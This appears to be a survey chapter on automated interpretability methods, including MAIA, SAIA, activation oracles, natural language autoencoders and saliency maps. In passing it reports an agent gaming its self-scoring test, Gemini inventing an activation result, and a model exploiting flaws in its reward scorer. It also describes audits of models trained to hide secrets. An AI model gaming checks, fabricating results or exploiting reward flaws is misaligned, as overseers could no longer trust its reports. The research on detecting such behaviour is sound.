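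### Select, hypothesize and verify

All the scores so far measure the quality of finished descriptions. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a check part of the method and discard descriptions that fail it.

They describe only units that respond much more strongly to some inputs than to others. To qualify, a unit's 99th-percentile activation divided by its median activation must exceed a threshold, usually 10. For each qualifying unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crop them to the active region and cluster the crops, so that a unit with two roles can get a separate description for each. They then use CLIP to propose two phrases per cluster as hypotheses.

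One way to verify a phrase is to generate images from it and measure the activation rate, which is the share of those images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit, CLIP produced the phrases "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from the images that activated it most strongly. Their activation rates were 26% and 98%, respectively, so only the second phrase was kept.

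On a ResNet-50, the final descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But the method's verification step drops every description whose rate is below the initial average, then averages the rest. If three descriptions had rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, dropping the first would raise the average from 60% to 80% without improving any of them. Without the verification step, the average was 73%, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58% but still benefits from leaving out units with no clear preference.

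For debugging, no description is often better than a wrong one, so discarding descriptions that fail the test makes sense. Like CoSy, the activation rate doesn't detect descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" would pass the test for the pets unit. The rate also depends on how well the generator draws the images. For a network that classifies satellite images, which the generator draws badly, the average rate fell to 75%, and CLIP-Dissect's fell to 43%.

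Ji and colleagues also went from describing a unit to testing its role in the network. When they removed a unit in the ResNet-50 that responded mainly to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals. A similar test for the bird classifier would be to remove a "water" unit and see whether the classifier still mistakes landbirds on water for waterbirds.

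## Using AI agents to form and test explanations

Ji and colleagues' method tests each phrase once and discards it if the test fails. A researcher would usually use the failure to find a better phrase. If a unit described as "lake" also responds to pictures of the open sea, the next guess might be "water". Several research groups have automated this cycle of testing and revision with an AI agent, meaning a language or vision-language model that writes and runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next one.

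An agent can generate new images to distinguish between explanations that fit a fixed set of photographs equally well. Suppose a bird classifier makes mistakes on photographs taken in dim forests. To find out whether the trees or the dim light cause the mistakes, the agent can generate images of gulls in a sunlit forest and gulls over a dim sea, run the classifier on both, and reject the explanation that predicts the wrong scores.

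### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that runs on OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V. An earlier agent from the same laboratory worked only with text. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, agents of that kind failed to accurately describe almost half of the functions in a benchmark.

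MAIA experiments by writing short Python programs that call a set of tools:

- One tool runs the unit under study on any image and returns its activation and the active region.
- Another finds the 15 photographs in a standard collection that activate the unit most.
- An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes new images from MAIA's prompts, and an image editor changes them on instruction.
- A separate copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to MAIA's hypotheses, describes images or summarises what they have in common.
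- A log keeps the results for later experiments.

The instructions tell MAIA to list several hypotheses, test all of them, revise the list after each experiment, and give a final description only after several experiments support it.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one such investigation. MAIA retrieved the photographs that most activated a unit. They showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks, so MAIA proposed facial expressions, chins or neckties as the cause. It then generated and edited images to test each one separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the unit's activation. Because the face was there before and after the edit, the increase is evidence for neckwear that the original photographs could not provide.

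MAIA can also study a classifier's output for a whole class instead of a single unit. For the labrador class, it found that a classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors.

To evaluate the descriptions, Shaham and colleagues had eight interpretability researchers investigate some of the same units with the same tools. The researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones. Other people then read a description and picked, from four sets of photographs, the set that strongly activated the unit. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table compares MAIA with these experts and with MILAN, the earlier captioning method.

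| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP's image network | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

MAIA compares less favourably with CLIP-Dissect, which only matches units to phrases from a list. When Shaham and colleagues generated images from both methods' descriptions, the average activation in ResNet-152 was 3.50 for MAIA and 3.37 for CLIP-Dissect, and in CLIP's network it was 3.41 and 3.36. MAIA had a clear lead only in DINO, with 1.93 against 0.44, and about nine tenths of that lead came from a single layer. In the later crowd study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, MAIA's descriptions predicted activations slightly worse than CLIP-Dissect's.

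Experiments are therefore probably not worth the trouble for routine descriptions of units. Captioning has also improved. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) wrote one-shot descriptions of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains, and images generated from these descriptions strongly activated 96% of the simulated neurons.

Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units from an object detector, so that they would know the correct description of each one. Some units responded to one thing, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog only when there was also a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. But every artificial unit has a correct description in words, which may not be true of real units.

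### An agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA stops when it has gathered what it treats as enough evidence. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test that the conclusion has to pass first. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looks for attributes that a model relies on to recognise something, such as flowers in the case of a vase. It works as follows:

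1. The agent experiments much as MAIA does and states a conclusion, for example that a model favours teddy bears in educational settings.
2. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All 20 ask for a teddy bear, but only the first ten include the attribute.
3. An image generator makes the images, and the model under study scores them.
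4. If the two sets' average scores are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it gets the images and scores back, along with the ten real photographs that score highest, and begins another round.

In the teddy bear example, the highest-scoring images showed a child interacting with the bear rather than educational settings in general, so the next round could investigate that interaction. The reflection prompt attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more likely to abandon it. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

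### A benchmark of planted reliances

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models that were known to rely on particular attributes. These attributes were of 18 types: five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as a clock being analog), and the gender and age of people near it.

They didn't train these models on biased data. Each one combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, the score for an image x is

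s(x) = O(x) if there is a bird on a beach

s(x) = (1 − α) · O(x) if there is a bird somewhere else

and a low random number if there is no bird. O(x) is the object detector's score, and α sets the strength of the reliance. If O(x) is 0.8, a bird in a forest scores 0.08 with α = 0.9 and 0.4 with α = 0.5.

This makes the correct answer far more certain than it is for a network trained on biased photographs, but the ground truth still depends on how the second network identifies beaches. The planted reliances are also simpler than those of most trained networks, since each is a rule that someone wrote in words.

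The main measure is the share of 20 new generated images for which a description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds of reflection and approached the level of the true descriptions. It levelled off early with α = 0.9, but with α = 0.5 it started lower, fluctuated at first and needed more rounds.

SAIA scored well above a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also beat the best of ten such agents working separately, so having more attempts doesn't fully explain the gain. However, this measure is almost the same as the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which gives SAIA an advantage. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. When the reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor, a modest improvement on the 50% expected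 from equally good descriptions.

About 30 of the models relied on associations that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that scores higher when a man wears the apron. SAIA did worse on these models, though reflection still helped. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations probably explain the difference.

In a smaller test, five models needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of them, and the MAIA-style agent found both for none. For five other models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both for only one. One of these models detected benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA described it as favouring traditional park benches in natural settings. An engineer debugging a model with two separate faults could easily get a description that blends them like this, or one that covers only one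 fault.

### Reliances in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. The agent concluded that CLIP associates teachers with classrooms and scientists with traditional laboratories. YOLOv8 appeared to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and it favoured cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

They then selected real photographs with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores, which are on different scales for the two models.

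| Model and object | Generated, with / without the attribute | Real, with / without the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference has the same direction in every row, but its size on generated images poorly predicted its size on real photographs. On real photographs, it nearly disappeared for wine glasses and was five times as large for cyclists.

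The pedestrian result is the most worrying, because a detector would usually ignore anything that scores 0.07. But the photographs without crosswalks may also show people who are smaller, further away or partly hidden. Editing the crosswalk out of photographs that have one, while leaving the pedestrian unchanged, would test whether its absence lowers the score.

### Training a model to find failures

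SAIA needs someone to name the object to investigate. A vision-language model can answer questions about almost anything in an image, so it is harder to know what to investigate. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to find questions that the vision-language model gets wrong.

Their system has three parts. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes two questions about it. The answerer, which is the model being debugged, answers them. A larger model, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. A valid question must be grammatical, stand alone, depend on the image and have one clear answer. Only the questioner changes during training, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a question is

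R = λ₁ (d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − λ₂ (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights. The questioner therefore gains only from valid questions that the answerer gets wrong, and loses from invalid ones.

The terms d₁ and d₂ reward variety. The first is 1 minus the question's similarity to the most similar earlier question that the answerer got wrong on the same photograph. The second is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the question's first two words have come up before. For a question with a similarity of 0.7 that begins with "How many", which has come up nine times, the two terms add up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. With an opening that hasn't come up before, they would add up to 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.

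The table shows results on 1,000 everyday photographs, with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as both questioner and answerer. ConMe is an earlier method that prompts for follow-up questions based on the answerer's first replies.

| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 84% | 32% | 109 |
| ConMe | 77% | 40% | 107 |
| Trained questioner | 83% | 48% | 126 |
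| Trained without d₁ and d₂ | 90% | 67% | 108 |

The last row has the highest failure rate, but that questioner had learned to repeat a few templates, such as "How many", that reliably caused mistakes, so an engineer would learn less from its questions.

Answerers made fewer mistakes as their size increased. Larger questioners found more mistakes: an 8-billion-parameter answerer got 29% of valid questions wrong with the 3-billion-parameter questioner and 39% wrong with a 7-billion-parameter one. Much larger models might behave differently.

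Thousands of failed questions are as hard to read through as thousands of misclassified photographs, so the researchers summarise them in four stages. First, a vision-language model lists the skills needed for each valid question. Second, a clustering program groups similar skills across all the methods, and a language model names each group. Third, the program merges near-identical names and assigns every question to the resulting skills. Finally, a language model sorts the skills into broader categories, such as spatial reasoning.

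A reader can then compare failure rates by skill. On the smaller questioner's questions about recognising signs, the three answerers, from smallest to largest, failed 58%, 49% and 50% of the time. On its questions about spotting fine differences, they failed 58%, 44% and 12% of the time. This suggests that a larger model of this kind would help with spotting fine differences but not much with recognising signs.

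These percentages are not error rates in ordinary use, because the questioner has learned to ask hard questions. They also don't show which skill caused a failure, because the average question requires 3.3 skills and a failure counts against all of them. For example, one question is about a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. The answerer could get this wrong by misreading the sign, confusing the directions or overlooking the light.

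### Weaknesses and safeguards

An agent that designs its own tests can favour its first idea. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a unit more than any photograph had, and described the unit in terms of that scene without trying anything else. Its instructions to revise hypotheses only when activations are higher than before may encourage this. The copy of GPT-4V that describes images without access to the hypotheses should help, but Shaham and colleagues' comparisons of tool sets did not measure its effect. There is better evidence that SAIA's test on new images helps, because the same kind of agent did worse without it.

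An agent with a built-in test can also end up optimizing for the test score. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, built an agent that describes features of a language model and let it score its own drafts. In one run it rephrased its description 45 times in a row, improving the score by 2%, without investigating the feature any further. In other runs it found a correct description and then replaced it with a worse one. Over 27 features it averaged 81.6%, no better than the 83.8% of a one-shot method.

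Human experts averaged only 67.6%, although they had investigated more carefully. For one feature, the one-shot description "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while an expert's description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A more complete description can score lower on tests like this, so an agent that tries to maximise its score may learn to leave things out.

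Faulty image tools cause a different kind of error. MAIA's image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much, and its generator had trouble producing images such as a flagpole without a flag. Shaham and colleagues therefore tell MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Switching to a better generator, DALL-E 3, improved MAIA's descriptions for two of the three networks.

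Li and colleagues tested SAIA's resistance to such faults by blanking half of the prompts it sent to the image generator, which then produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and changed its approach or ignored the bad images. In another test, a tie detector relied on the presence of a man, and the researchers varied how often the generator drew men when the prompt asked for "a person". SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. The second result is encouraging, but the test involved only one detector and one kind of bias.

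The language model can also invent results. When Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated. Newer models may do this less, but an agent's conclusions are still worth checking against the recorded outputs of its programs.

Two runs on the same model can reach different conclusions because both the language model and the image generator involve chance. In their comparison with ten separate agents, Li and colleagues keep only the best conclusion, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ten differed. Users could run an agent several times and check whether the conclusions agree, although runs that use the same language model may repeat the same mistakes.

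The same problem affects judges. The verifier used to train the questioner comes from the same model family as the answerers. If the verifier and an answerer both misread a certain kind of sign, the verifier will mark the wrong answer as correct, and the questioner will get no reward for finding a real failure. Training would then steer the questioner away from the mistakes that the two models share.

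For the final results, the researchers used a judge from another company, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people on 80% of judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of those about whether the answer was wrong. An independent judge can identify false alarms, but it can't recover questions that the questioner has learned not to generate.

Cost and running time limit how widely anyone can use these agents. Ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. Studying all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet classifier for three rounds each would cost about $900 and take three to six weeks on one graphics card. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or $3,900 to $17,000 for 10,000 features. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but affordable for the handful that remain after a selection step. An engineer could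 similarly use tags or CLIP-Dissect to find a few suspicious classes or units and run the agent only on those.

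## Asking questions in words about a language model's activations

An agent like SAIA learns about a model by running experiments on it. Another approach is to train a second model to translate the first one's activations into words. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for language models, so the model being debugged in this section writes text instead of classifying images.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of thousands of numbers for every token. The methods below describe whole vectors to find out what the model represents at one point in one text, whereas a unit's description summarises what that unit responds to across many inputs. These methods could expose faults that are hard to see in the output, such as a wrong inference about the user that affects an answer but is never stated in it.

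### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about the activations of a target model. The answering model, called the oracle, starts as a copy of the target, and training usually adjusts only a small set of added weights.

To ask about a film review, for example, a program runs the target on the review and records a few of its activations. The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder token for each recorded vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the target's vector vᵢ to the oracle's own vector hᵢ at each placeholder:

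hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 50, the program shrinks vᵢ to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore gets only the direction of the target's activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing hᵢ instead of adding to it, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the recorded activations, a task that needs no human labels. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions on topics such as sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about instructions the target was following, such as talking like a pirate.

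Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on targets with planted secrets. Each of 20 targets had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability method. Another target followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other method. In a third test, an auditing agent had to work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. It scored 2 out of 5 whether it used the oracle or a rival method, meaning it identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful.

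These results are impressive because the oracle's training included no activations from altered models. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that gets the target to continue a message beginning "The secret is". That method needs no access to activations, so it makes sense to try it first.

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to detect, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can push its activations in a consistent direction. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that an oracle could detect a push towards "pirate" that was too slight for a language model to detect from the target's output. The oracle did much worse on ordinary questions.

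### Vague answers and guesses from nearby text

Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle about a model that was reasoning through puzzles and calculations. Of 77 answers, 38 were generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When the problem involved counting arrangements of plates, one answer described the model as considering the letters in the word "BANANA".

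A correct answer may come only from the surrounding text. Most of the oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct those words from the activations and use them to answer. This is called text inversion, and an auditor could get the same answer by reading the text.

To control for text inversion, the researchers gave the target model puzzles with and without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They recorded activations over words that were identical in both versions and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact. In another experiment, on politically censored topics, the oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them, because it had already learned the facts.

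In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training to address these problems. They had a language model split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also used the target's own writing for the word-prediction task, supplied activations from five adjacent layers, and doubled the strength of the added vectors.

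They built a set of 11 tests called AObench to measure the effect. One test uses the same words in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers change. The overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness remains a serious problem.

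Bauer and colleagues describe marginal gains in capability but substantial gains in ease of use. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched simple probes but never significantly beat them. In one run, they trained a model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider a single run strong evidence, but it is still unclear how much the activations add when an auditor already has the text.

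Some of the earlier failures may be partly due to how people scored the answers. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". But its probability of "yes" was usually higher for the sycophantic answers, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar test with a larger model, so the bias toward "no" may not explain the whole difference.

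### Deciding which answers to trust

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of how likely it is to be right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate that likelihood on the secret-word task. They tested each method on four oracles, with 6,000 samples per oracle made by combining 20 secret words, 100 messages to the target and three questions to the oracle.

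Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A method can do well on this measure by always reporting the oracle's overall accuracy, which wouldn't help anyone choose between answers. The researchers therefore also report the AUC, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The table gives the range over the four oracles.

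| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

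Scoring the listed words worked best and also made the oracle more accurate. Most wrong answers in free text contained none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote something like "secret" or "password", and such words take probability away from the right one. For example, if the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.30, "blue" 0.10 and the other 19 candidates 0.05 in total, it would write "secret" in free text. If only the 20 candidates are scored, "blue" ranks first with 0.10 / 0.15 = 67%.

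Someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't have a list of possible answers, so they need a measure of confidence that works on free text. The most reliable one that needed no labelled examples was the share of twenty sampled answers that agreed. In a separate test on secret words, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement can't catch a mistake that the oracle, the model answering the questions, makes every time. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, the oracle predicted "the number 10" for one calculation after another, whatever the real result.

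The oracles' written confidence scores were useless. One oracle wrote "100" for almost every answer, and another reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses no questions. One model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

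Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length one, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

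The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Before the main training, the researchers train both models on summaries of texts written by Claude, which brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

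The descriptions helped researchers debug an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its reply in Russian, which suggested that it had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found such examples. Retraining without them would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

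In another test, auditing agents investigated a model that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause, but agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. When agents could search the early training data, which contained planted documents about the flaws, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder's descriptions added nothing.

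### Good reconstruction with false sentences

The loss can be low even when the descriptions are false. If the verbalizer wrote "forest" for every text about a lake and "lake" for every text about a forest, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and the error would be as low as with correct descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

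A true statement can also go unrewarded. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length one, the smallest possible average error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Imagine four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

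In practice, the early training on summaries keeps words close to their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened reconstruction, so the two models probably don't share a private code. But this doesn't test whether the descriptions are true, because a false description stays false when it is paraphrased.

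The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

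Lek and colleagues compared the descriptions from four publicly released autoencoders with the texts behind the activations. The texts contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time, so a description can be very informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. Some of the unsupported claims may still be correct about the model that produced the activations, since the text can't confirm a claim about what that model predicts will come next.

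Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, whereas Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved in three open models. The two studies used different models and judged claims differently, but neither result suggests that better reconstruction alone will solve the problem. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, not just their average. It limited the increase in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

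Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made them vague. A description can also be accurate about the text but wrong about the model's reasoning, which is harder to check.

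Other tests give some evidence that descriptions do more than restate the text. The target model, Qwen3-8B, was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But longer training made some descriptions less useful. After the early stages, descriptions mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems less often, even as reconstruction kept improving.

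### Use with vision models

Neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders appear to have been adapted for image classifiers yet. One obstacle is that both methods start from a copy of the target model, and an image classifier can't generate text. A separate language model would have to learn to interpret the classifier's activations. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which language models explained the activations of other language models, though they explained their own activations better.

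The closest work uses vision-language models, which can already write, so it doesn't need to train an oracle. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) takes the components that such a model uses to read printed words in images and combines their weights into one matrix. This matrix converts the activations for any part of an image into related words, even where the image contains no text. Researchers have also strengthened a single feature in the image-processing part of such a model while showing it a blank image, then asked the model what it saw. For an ordinary bird classifier, the nearest equivalents are still the maps from its activations into CLIP's space.

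## Comparing word descriptions with saliency maps and probes

Saliency maps and probes are older alternatives to word descriptions. Both work on an ordinary image classifier without captions or a language model. If they already let an engineer discover that a bird classifier relies on the background, a sentence describing the problem adds little except convenience. Several research groups have planted bugs in classifiers to test how well the older tools reveal them, but direct comparisons with word descriptions are rare.

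### How a saliency map assigns importance

Most saliency maps start from the gradient, which measures how much a class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. The gradient can mislead when the classifier is already certain. If a photograph contains plenty of water, slightly more or less of it may not affect the "waterbird" score. The gradient for the water pixels is then near zero, even if the prediction depended on the water.

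Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank image, usually a black one, and gradually fading the photograph in. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by how much each pixel has changed:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the photograph, x̄ is the blank image, i is a pixel, F is the class score, and α goes from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full photograph).

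Suppose an image has only two inputs, water w and bill b, and the "waterbird" score is F = 2w + wb. The blank image has w = b = 0 and the photograph has w = b = 1. The gradient for water is 2 + b, which averages 2.5 along the path, and the gradient for the bill is w, which averages 0.5. Water therefore gets 2.5 and the bill 0.5. These add up to 3, which is the difference between the scores of the photograph and the blank image. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, so the map divides up the whole score.

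The choice of blank image affects the result. If the blank image is black, xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a cormorant's black feathers get no importance even if the classifier depends on them.

Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each channel k of this layer produces a small grid of activations Aᵏ, typically 7 × 7 for a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the channel's Z grid positions, and adds up the weighted grids:

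wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

If a channel that responds to water has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to bills has a weight of 0.2, a cell with a water activation of 2 scores 1.0 and one with a bill activation of 1.5 scores 0.3. The program then enlarges the grid to cover the photograph. Each cell spans 32 × 32 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image, so the map shows a region rather than an outline.

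When the bird classifier labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, both maps should highlight the trees. The user still has to work out which feature of that region matters, since the trees, their texture and the dim light under them are all in the same place. They also have to look at many more maps to learn whether the classifier treats other photographs the same way.

### Probes and concept vectors

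A linear probe starts from a concept that the user chooses. To test for water, the user collects photographs with and without it, records the network's activations h for each one, and trains a small classifier on them:

p(water | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + c)))

Training sets the weights v and the constant c. If the probe recognises water in 95% of new photographs, the activations contain information about water.

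The network may not use the information a probe detects. Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ for the shape of the bird and h₂ for water, and the "waterbird" score is F = h₁. A probe with weights (0, 1) detects water perfectly, but changing h₂ never changes the score. Such unused information is likely in a network first trained on a broad collection of photographs, because learning to sort birds doesn't require it to discard everything else.

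A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the concept. In the Waterbirds training set, where bird and background usually match, a probe that detects only the kind of bird would get the background right 95% of the time. The user can avoid this by training the probe on photographs in which the two kinds of bird are equally common on each background.

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, goes a step further and measures whether the concept affects the output. It takes the probe's weights v as the direction of the concept and calculates how quickly the score for class k rises as the activations move in that direction:

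S(x) = ∇ₕFₖ(h) · v

TCAV score = share of the images of class k for which S(x) > 0

In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), so S is 0, and TCAV correctly indicates that water has no influence. If the score were F = h₁ + 0.8h₂, S would be 0.8. But if the user's water photographs also contained more waterbirds, v might be (0.6, 0.8), and S would be 0.6 even for the classifier that ignores water. An arbitrary direction can also give a high score by chance, so users normally train v many times and test whether the result is statistically significant.

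The table compares what these tools and a word description offer someone who is debugging the bird classifier.

| Tool | What the user has to choose | What the user sees | What the user must still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | A photograph and a class | Scattered pixels, mostly on the trees | What about the trees matters, and whether this holds for other photographs |
| Grad-CAM | A photograph and a class | A bright patch over the trees | The same, with less detail about location |
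| Linear probe | A concept, with example photographs | "Water: 95% accuracy" | Whether the classifier uses the concept |
| TCAV | A concept, with example photographs, and a class | A high score for water and "waterbird" | Whether the reliance causes errors, and which other concepts to test |
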